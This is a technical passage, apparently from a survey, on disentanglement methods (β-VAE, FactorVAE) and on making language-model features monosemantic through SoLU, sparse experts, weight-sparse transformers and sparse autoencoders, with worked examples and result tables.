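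For a single unit, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, but such a unit carries no information. If the means instead vary from image to image so that the unit's values over the whole data set still follow the fixed Gaussian, the average divergence is −ln σ. This is 0.69 for a rough unit with σ = 0.5 and 2.30 for a precise one with σ = 0.1. Multiplying by β = 4 gives penalties of 2.77 and 9.21. Training therefore makes a unit precise only if the precision improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty.

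Higgins and colleagues expected a large β to produce disentangled codes because it forces the network to describe images efficiently, and because the fixed Gaussian treats the units as independent. They offered this as a hypothesis. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, made the argument more exact by splitting the penalty, averaged over the data, into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

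The first part, I(x; z), is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much information the code holds about the image. The second part is zero when q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole data set, equals the fixed Gaussian. The units of that Gaussian are independent, so a larger β pushes the code's units towards independence. But β also multiplies the first part, so a larger β reduces the information the code holds about each image and makes reconstruction worse.

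Independence is also not enough for disentanglement. A round Gaussian has independent units after any rotation, and Higgins and colleagues note that older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), produce independent units that generally don't match the factors. Separate noise on each unit can favour the right axes. Suppose that good reconstruction requires noise of at most 0.1 in an object's position and at most 0.5 in its size. A code with one unit for each factor has a penalty of about 3.00 (2.30 for position and 0.69 for size). If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, both units contribute equally to the reading of position, so both need σ = 0.1 and the penalty rises to 4.61. The objective favours the aligned code only because the factors need different precision. If both needed 0.1, the two codes would have the same penalty. More generally, an impossibility theorem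 shows that unsupervised training can't be guaranteed to find the right axes without further assumptions.

Raising β made the reconstructed images blurrier, and some factors disappeared from the code, especially those that change only a few pixels. Disentanglement itself also got worse when β was too high, because a code with too little capacity for all the factors has to blend them. The best value depends on the data and the size of the code. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They chose β either with a score that requires some labels or by varying one unit at a time and looking at how the picture changed. Although the training uses no labels, the choice of β depends on a person's idea of the right factors.

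### A penalty on dependence alone

Kim and Mnih argued that disentanglement doesn't require a heavier penalty on the information in the code. Their method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts

γ KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

where d is the number of units and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence compares the actual distribution of codes with the one that would result if each unit kept its own distribution but varied independently of the others. Statisticians call it the total correlation. For two Gaussian units it is 0.14 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.83 if their correlation is 0.9. It is zero if they are independent.

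Computing the total correlation exactly is impractical, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network. They take a batch of codes and shuffle the values of each unit separately across the images, which preserves each unit's distribution but breaks the dependence between units. The second network learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. The average of ln(D/(1 − D)) over real codes estimates the total correlation, where D is the probability the network assigns to a code being real. When the two kinds of code are indistinguishable, D is one half and the estimate is zero. In practice the estimates were consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training.

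Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, independently proposed an equivalent penalty that needs no second network. They instead use an estimate from random samples, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes as tractable but biased.

A low total correlation doesn't prove that a code is disentangled. If the encoder ignores the image and always outputs the fixed Gaussian, the total correlation is zero and the code is useless. Kim and Mnih therefore compare methods at equal reconstruction error. The penalty also assumes that the factors are independent. In photographs of people, age and grey hair are correlated, so a code with one unit for each would have a positive total correlation, and the penalty would discourage it. Kim and Mnih accept that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic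 data better than most realistic data.

### Success on five known factors

Higgins and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic data set now known as dSprites. Each image shows a white heart, oval or square on a black background. The shape can have 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and the data set contains one image for every combination, 737,280 in all. This makes the five factors exactly independent, and every image is labeled with its correct value for each factor.

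To score a code, they held one factor fixed, varied the others at random, and measured how much each unit differed between pairs of images. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from these differences. For example, a unit that tracks only size does not differ between two shapes of the same size.

| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| β-VAE with β = 4 | 99.2% |
| First ten components from PCA | 84.9% |
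| InfoGAN, another unsupervised image generator | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |

The β-VAE had ten units. One tracked horizontal position, another vertical position and a third size, whereas in the ordinary VAE every unit but one carried at least two factors. Two units of the β-VAE shared rotation, apparently as the sine and cosine of the angle. Using two units is reasonable because an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, where a single number would have to jump. These units went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the oval and four for the square, which looks the same after every quarter turn. But by the strict standard, rotation lacks completeness because it occupies two units. Higgins and colleagues also list no unit for shape.

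Kim and Mnih showed that a model can score highly despite larger failures. With shape left out of the test, one β-VAE scored 100 per cent although its code captured only position and size, not rotation. The classifier could still identify rotation by elimination, because if position and size both varied, rotation must have been the fixed factor. They replaced the classifier's input with the single unit that varied least, after putting all units on the same scale. On this stricter score, β-VAE averaged about 0.73 at its best and FactorVAE about 0.82, with nearly equal reconstruction error.

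Neither method captured shape reliably, partly because a Gaussian unit suits a quantity better than a choice between three categories. Yet a version of InfoGAN with a three-way unit for shape tended to encode position in it instead. On a harder data set of 3D scenes with six factors, the best runs of both β-VAE and FactorVAE scored 1.00, but Kim and Mnih found that, across many runs, both methods had trouble separating shape from size. Even with independent factors and more than enough units, training could produce good disentanglement but did not guarantee it.

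When the factors are unknown, people can only vary one unit at a time and inspect the pictures. The results can still be useful. After training on pictures of chairs, the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues generated an armchair with the base of an office chair, a combination absent from the data.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

A language model has no comparable list of factors, and a penalty that pushes each unit's values toward a Gaussian distribution suits sparse concepts badly. Researchers have instead tried to set up training so that it favors giving a concept its own neuron. Ordinary training pushes against this, since in toy models superposition lowers the loss when features are sparse.

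Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get by far the largest shares. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but the one on a single neuron keeps nearly all of its length while the one spread over four neurons shrinks to length 1, so a feature that aligns with a neuron has an advantage.

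In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation of what activated a neuron for 35 per cent of neurons in ordinary models and 60 per cent in SoLU models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. A model with SoLU alone performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, a step that rescales the layer's output to a standard spread, removed this loss in performance and preserved the gain in interpretable neurons.

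However, the rescaling may restore what SoLU suppresses. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its feature lies across many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges the vector again. In fact the denominator of the softmax cancels, so

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where spread-out features are small, but later layers receive these features after the LayerNorm has restored their size. They concluded that SoLU may make some features clearer by "hiding" others, which become even harder to interpret, though they still considered it a net gain. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is good evidence that people can explain more of the neurons, but it doesn't establish that they can explain more of what the model represents.

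### One neuron and four features

Bricken and colleagues later took activation sparsity to its limit by training models with one-hot activations, in which only one neuron is active at a time. This rules out superposition, because two active features can't overlap in the same activation vector. They had expected this to produce monosemantic neurons while greatly reducing performance, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

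They explained this with a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever the neuron fires, and the loss is zero. For the other three features the neuron is off, so the model can only give each of their tokens a probability of 1/3, with a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two possible tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 on every input. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition.

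The difference comes from how much information the neuron's state conveys. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4 = 1.39. A neuron that is on for a quarter of inputs reduces the loss by 0.56, and one that is on for half of them reduces it by 0.69, the most that any on–off signal can convey. A neuron for a feature present on 1 per cent of inputs would reduce it by only 0.06. The incentive to combine features is therefore strongest for rare features, the kind that researchers hope to represent with one neuron each.

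The result depends on the frequencies and the loss function. The table also includes squared error between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

| How common A, B, C and D are | Loss function | Neuron fires for A | Neuron fires for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25% each | Squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.44 |
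| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | Squared error | 0.20 | 0.28 |

When a model is trained with squared error and its features are equally frequent, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions can have the same loss. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the monosemantic solution may even have a lower loss if some features are more important than others. Jermyn and colleagues found toy models of this kind in which the monosemantic and polysemantic minima have the same loss, so guiding training towards the monosemantic minimum would not increase it.

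Because language models train on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture can't make them fully monosemantic. They instead fitted dictionaries after training, using squared error as the loss. Their example supports a narrower conclusion, that activation sparsity alone is insufficient when there are too few neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss in the example would be zero, so combining features couldn't lower it. For a language model with millions of rare features, such a layer may be too wide to be practical, but the obstacle would then be the computing resources it requires.

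### Does decorrelation make neurons monosemantic?

Other researchers have asked whether monosemantic neurons help or harm a model's performance. Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that reducing monosemanticity improves models, and *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* responds to their work. They compared models of different sizes using a proxy for monosemanticity, the product of the length of a neuron's input weights and its bias. The proxy showed no consistent trend with size in either the Pythia or the GPT-2 models. In the Pythia family, it was higher for the model with 410 million parameters than for the one with 6.9 billion, which might suggest that stronger models are less monosemantic, but it was lower for the model with 1 billion than for the one with 1.4 billion. Even a consistent trend would be weak evidence, since models can differ in their training data and methods as well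 as in size.

The reply in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* compares versions of the same model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. DPO raised the proxy in the early layers of three GPT-2 models. It also made the activations of a Llama model for different inputs less similar to one another, which the paper calls feature decorrelation and treats as a second proxy. The next step was to encourage decorrelation directly, by adding a small multiple of

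‖zzᵀ − I‖²

to the DPO objective. Here zzᵀ contains the correlations between activations, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when all the correlations between different activations vanish.

On a test of toxic language, GPT-3.5 judged whether answers met the criteria. With the added penalty, the share of acceptable answers rose from the 44 per cent achieved with DPO alone to 56 per cent for Llama-2-7b, and from 30 to 43 per cent for its chat version. For Llama-3-8b, it rose only from 56 to 57 per cent, while an ordinary sparsity penalty reached 58. The added penalty seems to help in some cases, possibly because it reduces overfitting to a small set of preferences.

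It is much less clear that monosemanticity caused the improvement. The theoretical argument for the proxy starts from a matrix W whose columns are feature directions, and notes that WᵀW is diagonal when those directions don't overlap. But if R is any rotation, then

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW

so the measure has the same value whether each feature has its own neuron or every neuron mixes several features. Decorrelation can show that features interfere less, but not that they line up with neurons. The paper also lists words associated with prominent MLP dimensions after training with the penalty. In the last layer of the model trained on toxic language, these include "killed", "attacked" and "injured". This is more direct evidence of meaningful units, though a few lists can't show how many neurons have a single meaning. The experiments therefore don't settle whether monosemantic neurons improve performance.

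### Experts with a single neuron

A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer into many small networks, called experts, and a gating network chooses a few of them for each token. Most of the parameters are idle at any moment, so the model can have many more of them for the same amount of computation. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to one neuron without an activation function. The gating network selects eight neurons from a large pool, and the layer computes

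Σ gᵢ wᵢᵒᵘᵗ (wᵢⁱⁿ · z)

where z is the input, wᵢⁱⁿ is the direction that neuron i reads, wᵢᵒᵘᵗ is the direction that it writes, gᵢ is its gating weight, and the sum covers the selected neurons. The full layer adds up several such sums in parallel. Once the gating network has made its choice, everything else is linear, so a researcher can analyse the layer's effect on a token with ordinary matrix methods.

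Schug compared language models with up to 4 billion parameters at four fixed amounts of training computation and found that the tiny experts lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function. The models compared had equal training computation but not equal size, and the best models with tiny experts store many more parameters than ordinary ones.

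The evidence for interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug treated the set of neurons selected for a token as a circuit and looked for other tokens with similar circuits. The nearest matches for "dog" included other animals, and character names matched other names. For "wore", even the closest circuits were quite different, and their tokens had no apparent relation to it in meaning. Interventions also showed that the circuits play a causal role when the model recalls facts.

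These results concern groups of neurons, and a group can have a clear meaning even if each of its neurons belongs to many unrelated groups, much as a letter occurs in many words. Choosing a few neurons per token is also a form of activation sparsity, which did not produce monosemantic neurons in Bricken and colleagues' experiments. Schug's results count against the view that more interpretable models must perform worse, but they don't show that neurons can be made monosemantic without hurting performance.

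### Models with few connections

Restricting weights has produced the clearest examples of interpretable neurons in a language model trained for the purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code at OpenAI and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero. With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

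They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do the task when every other neuron or channel was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. They were also necessary for the tasks, since removing them and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance.

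The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines how the model closes the string. The second neuron resembles a disentangled unit more than a sparse feature, since it represents a factor with two values. Whether it has one meaning or two depends on the list of concepts, as with the coloured shapes.

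A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the average would become too small in a long list and the model would close the list wrongly. They confirmed the error in the full model, and it also occurred in dense models of similar ability. A confirmed prediction like this is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the inputs that activate a neuron, because the prediction could easily have failed.

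Even so, the models are not fully monosemantic. When Gao and colleagues checked the units of the quotation circuit on the whole training distribution, only some had exactly one meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also did other things. This fits the argument from the single-neuron example, since these models are also trained with cross-entropy loss. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that their networks, with thousands of units per layer, are too narrow.

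Individual connections also become easier to understand in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed improved its interpretability but worsened its predictions. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think training methods and hardware use can be improved, but don't expect sparse models to become as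 efficient as dense ones.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. In one test, they switched the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type from its double-mark value to its single-mark value. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary. The method leaves the dense model's weights unchanged, so that model keeps its efficiency.

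## Extracting sparse features from a trained model

Researchers can also fit a dictionary of directions to the activations of a trained model. This leaves the model unchanged, so its performance is unaffected. An overcomplete dictionary can encode the same activation in many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

### The sparse autoencoder

A researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records the activations of one layer, and tries to write each recorded vector x as

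x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where b is again a constant vector, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) its strength. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes all the strengths in one step:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The matrix Wₑ has one row of weights for each feature, and a negative constant in bₑ keeps a feature at zero until its weighted sum of the activations is large enough. The decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average of

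‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ, so using a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Fixing the length of each direction at 1 stops the autoencoder from doubling every direction and halving every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

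The L1 penalty also distorts feature strengths. If only one feature is active, with true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Setting weak values to zero can remove false readings, but the penalty also lowers every correct one, an effect called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believe shrinkage significantly harms their autoencoders. They tried a different penalty, which improved their indirect measures of quality but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they could not explain.

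Two common variants control the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so every input has the same limit. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty is proportional to the number of active features, known as L0. Suppose the encoder gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the first two, as does JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.4. If the next input gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, TopK still keeps two but JumpReLU keeps only the first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU because earlier work had found that it balances sparsity and accuracy slightly better than TopK. However, JumpReLU is harder to train because the number of active features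 changes in jumps. This gives no useful gradient for adjusting the thresholds, so training relies on an approximation.

All these versions measure success by squared error, which gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and these need not be the ones that most affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues review an alternative called end-to-end training, which takes the model's later computation into account. In one study, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, while an end-to-end version used two. End-to-end training also caused less than 45 per cent of the usual increase in the model's loss, with the same number of active features. But an autoencoder trained only to preserve the final output can do so through different computations from the original model's, which makes it a poor guide to how that model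 works.

### One activation, infinitely many codes

A small example shows why the rule for choosing strengths matters. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose that the model's activation is (1/2, √3/2). This equals d₁ + d₂, so the code (1, 1, 0) reconstructs it exactly. It also equals −d₃, so the code (0, 0, −1) does too. The three directions add up to zero, which means that adding the same number t to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. Every code of the form

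(1 + t, 1 + t, t)

is therefore an exact solution, and there are infinitely many of them.

| t | Code | Active features | Sum of absolute strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| −1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) | 3 | 1.5 |
| −1 | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |

All these codes have zero squared error, so the error doesn't distinguish between them. A ReLU encoder can't output negative strengths, so t must be zero or more. Within that range, (1, 1, 0) has the fewest active features and the smallest sum. If negative strengths are allowed, (0, 0, −1) has fewer active features and a smaller sum of absolute values.

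Suppose d₁ stands for French, d₂ for legal text and d₃ for computer code. The activation then means either that the input is a French legal text or that it contains a negative amount of computer code. The first reading is more natural, since a text can't contain a negative amount of code. But some variables can be positive or negative. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, one neuron was positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. A dictionary without negative strengths needs two entries for such a variable. Which reading is right depends on what the model uses the directions for. The activation can't show this, because it is the same point in the plane under both readings. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a sparse autoencoder variant specifically for anticorrelated features.

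TopK resolves the ambiguity only if k is small enough. With k = 2, it permits (1, 1, 0) but not (2, 2, 1). With k = 3, it permits both, and their loss is equal because both are exact and TopK does not penalize large strengths. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the same problem occurs when an activation vector lies along a single dominant direction. TopK can reconstruct it with one feature in that direction, or with several features at an angle to it whose sideways components cancel. An L1 penalty is lower for the single aligned feature, because the others need larger strengths to produce the same result. This also affects how closely the features from separate training runs match.

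The L1 penalty is also biased towards combined features. If a fourth direction, (1/2, √3/2), is added to the dictionary, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of 1, whereas the strengths of d₁ and d₂ sum to 2. The penalty therefore favours a single entry for French legal text over separate entries for French and for legal text. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may favour such combined features too strongly, which matters when deciding how specific a feature should be.

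### A long vector from a short one

According to Bricken and colleagues, overcompleteness makes this task "very different" from earlier attempts at sparse disentanglement. They cite Makhzani and Frey, who had already used TopK to encourage sparse codes. The difference is in how much the encoder has to infer. A β-VAE's encoder turns thousands of pixels into about ten numbers, whereas the largest autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* turns 512 numbers into 131,072. Even if the autoencoder matched the 512 numbers exactly, 130,560 feature strengths would still be free to vary, compared with one in the example in the plane.

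The inference is possible only because most of the strengths are zero. Even then, finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With 4,096 directions, there are more than 11 billion ways to choose three active ones. Older methods of dictionary learning search for a good code step by step or solve an easier version of the problem for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods before settling on a sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access. The autoencoder's encoder has one linear map and one ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers.

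However, such a simple encoder can miss the right code even if the dictionary is perfect. In the earlier example of three directions in the plane, suppose that each input activates at most two of them, always with strength 1. The encoder should give the first feature a strength of 1 for d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, and zero when nothing is active. Before the ReLU, the feature's value is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If that value is 1 at d₁ + d₂ and at d₁ + d₃, it must also be 1 halfway between them, at ½d₁. But if it is 1 at both ½d₁ and d₁, it must also be 1 at the origin, where it should be zero or less, so no choice of weights and constant can produce the right code for all these inputs.

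An algorithm that tried every pair of directions would find all these codes. The encoder's errors matter less if pairs are rare, so the encoder works best on very sparse features. A reconstruction can therefore be poor because the dictionary lacks a direction or because the encoder misreads one that the dictionary contains, and the reconstruction error alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

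Recovery can be guaranteed under stronger assumptions. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues propose a training method that adjusts each feature's constant to control how often the feature is active. They prove that the method recovers every feature if the activations are sparse random mixtures that follow their statistical model. They also tested a practical version on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The true features of these models are unknown, so the tests can't confirm that the guarantee applies to them.

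### The first large demonstration

*Towards Monosemanticity* is the founding demonstration of the approach, although others were working on it at the same time. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on sparse autoencoders while their own team was still considering several options. Bricken's team studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer has 512 neurons. The model was small enough that experiments took little compute, and a feature's effect on its output is easy to calculate because it is nearly linear.

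Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. More training data made the features seem sharper and easier to interpret. Some features stopped responding to any input during training, so the researchers periodically reset those features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

To measure how much of the layer's function a dictionary preserves, they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction and let the model predict text as usual. The share of the loss recovered, in the notation of *From States to Dynamics* (2026), is

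(H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H_clean)

where H_clean is the model's normal loss, H₀ is its loss when the activations are set to zero, and H_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction. If zeroing the layer raises the loss from 3 to 4, for example, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.21 recovers 79 per cent. This was the result for the dictionary with 4,096 features. The one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent, so a dictionary 32 times as large reduced the shortfall from 21 to 5.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advise caution about these numbers. They expect many rare features to account for the remaining loss, with each additional gain requiring more of them, and they suspect that some features still have unrelated meanings when weakly active.

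The dictionary also contains features that inspecting single neurons would miss. One responds to Arabic script, and its direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In blinded ratings, the features were generally much easier to interpret than neurons. These results are good evidence that directions can be clearer units than neurons, at least in a small model. However, the recovered loss measures only whether the features together preserve the layer's function, not whether each feature has a single meaning.

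### Millions of features and a large remainder

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger dictionaries contained more working features, but also more entries that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Inactive | Active at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
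| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues expect that better training could reduce the share of features that don't work. All three dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to total variance, so it measures how closely a dictionary reconstructs the activations, not how well it preserves the model's predictions.

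The dictionaries lacked features for some concepts that the model could use. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one divided by the dictionary's number of working features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

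A dictionary can represent a concept without having a feature dedicated to it. For instance, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. But relying on such combinations makes a dictionary less monosemantic in practice, because a reader has to consider several features to find one concept.

Templeton and colleagues think they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the model. They estimate that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model did. They also had no direct measure of success, because low squared error and high sparsity are only proxies for interpretability and nobody knows the right balance between the two.

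### Dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

Recent public releases cover more models and layers, usually with much smaller dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with TopK dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Shi and colleagues note that the 30 million entries in the first Gemma Scope don't establish that there are 30 million distinct features, since its developers think many entries overlap.

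Newer dictionaries appear to preserve almost all of a model's performance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries of about 64,000 features recovered between 97 and 99 per cent of the loss in Qwen3-8B, with roughly 63 to 170 features active per token. With about 86 features active per token, a hundredfold increase in training data raised the share only from 98.4 to 98.9 per cent.

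Percentages like these are not comparable with the 79 per cent in *Towards Monosemanticity*, because the result depends on how much damage zeroing the activations does. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything that the model has computed up to that layer, so even a harmful reconstruction can get a high score. The results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) make this clear. In one set of tests on the residual stream, JumpReLU autoencoders gave these results:

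| Active features per token | Loss recovered | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 92.2% | 0.579 |
| 38 | 95.1% | 0.365 |
| 75 | 97.0% | 0.221 |
| 626 | 99.9% | 0.007 |

Although the autoencoder recovers 97 per cent of the loss, the increase of 0.221 raises perplexity by about 25 per cent, assuming natural logarithms. With 626 active features, the loss increases by almost nothing, but explaining a single activation then requires reading hundreds of features.

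Variance explained can also be misleading because a few coordinates of the residual stream take extremely large values on certain tokens. In some models, these values make one direction account for nearly all the variance. If that direction contains 90 per cent of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30 per cent of the remaining variance, the total error is only 3 per cent. Delisle and Tan found an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their own autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

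They also measured dictionaries that other groups had released. The examples below come from layers near the middle of each model, and the last column excludes the dominant direction.

| Model | Features | Active per token | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 131,072 | 32 | 15% | 15% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 65,536 | 74 | 18% | 22% |
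| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 65,536 | 60 | 11% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 131,072 | 35 | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, without extreme activations | 65,536 | 100 | 28% | 28% |

The Gemma 3 dictionary scores best on total variance but only mid-group in the last column. The Gemma 3 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested, all from the smaller end of the release, left between 11 and 36 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The table can't be used to rank the training methods, because the models and the numbers of active features differ, but it does show that substantial unexplained variance is still normal.

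The condition on the Qwen3 row matters because the Qwen-Scope team removed extreme activations from the training data. These make up only about 0.8 per cent of the activations in Delisle and Tan's test. When Delisle and Tan included them and used the dictionary with 50 active features, the squared error outside the dominant direction was about 21 times the variance there. The dictionary is therefore usable on ordinary tokens but fails badly on tokens with extreme activations.

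Delisle and Tan suggest handling the dominant direction separately by subtracting it from each activation, training the autoencoder on what remains and adding it back after reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested, so most of that error must have other causes.

Larger dictionaries and more active features don't reliably remove a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, He and colleagues found that raising the target from 80 to 160 active features barely changed the variance explained, although it generally improved the model's predictions. For the outputs of attention layers, a dictionary of 65,000 features restored performance less consistently than one of 16,000. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Google DeepMind team behind the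 release has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

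## Choosing how fine a feature should be

A larger dictionary adds concepts that a smaller one lacked and splits concepts that the smaller one represented as one. Whoever sets its size therefore also decides, often without meaning to, what counts as one concept. In disentanglement research, the list of factors determines this. The dSprites data set, for example, lists rotation as one factor with 40 values, although its makers could have listed each angle as a separate concept. SAE users have no such list, so what counts as one concept depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and how often each concept occurs in the training text.

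### From one base64 feature to many

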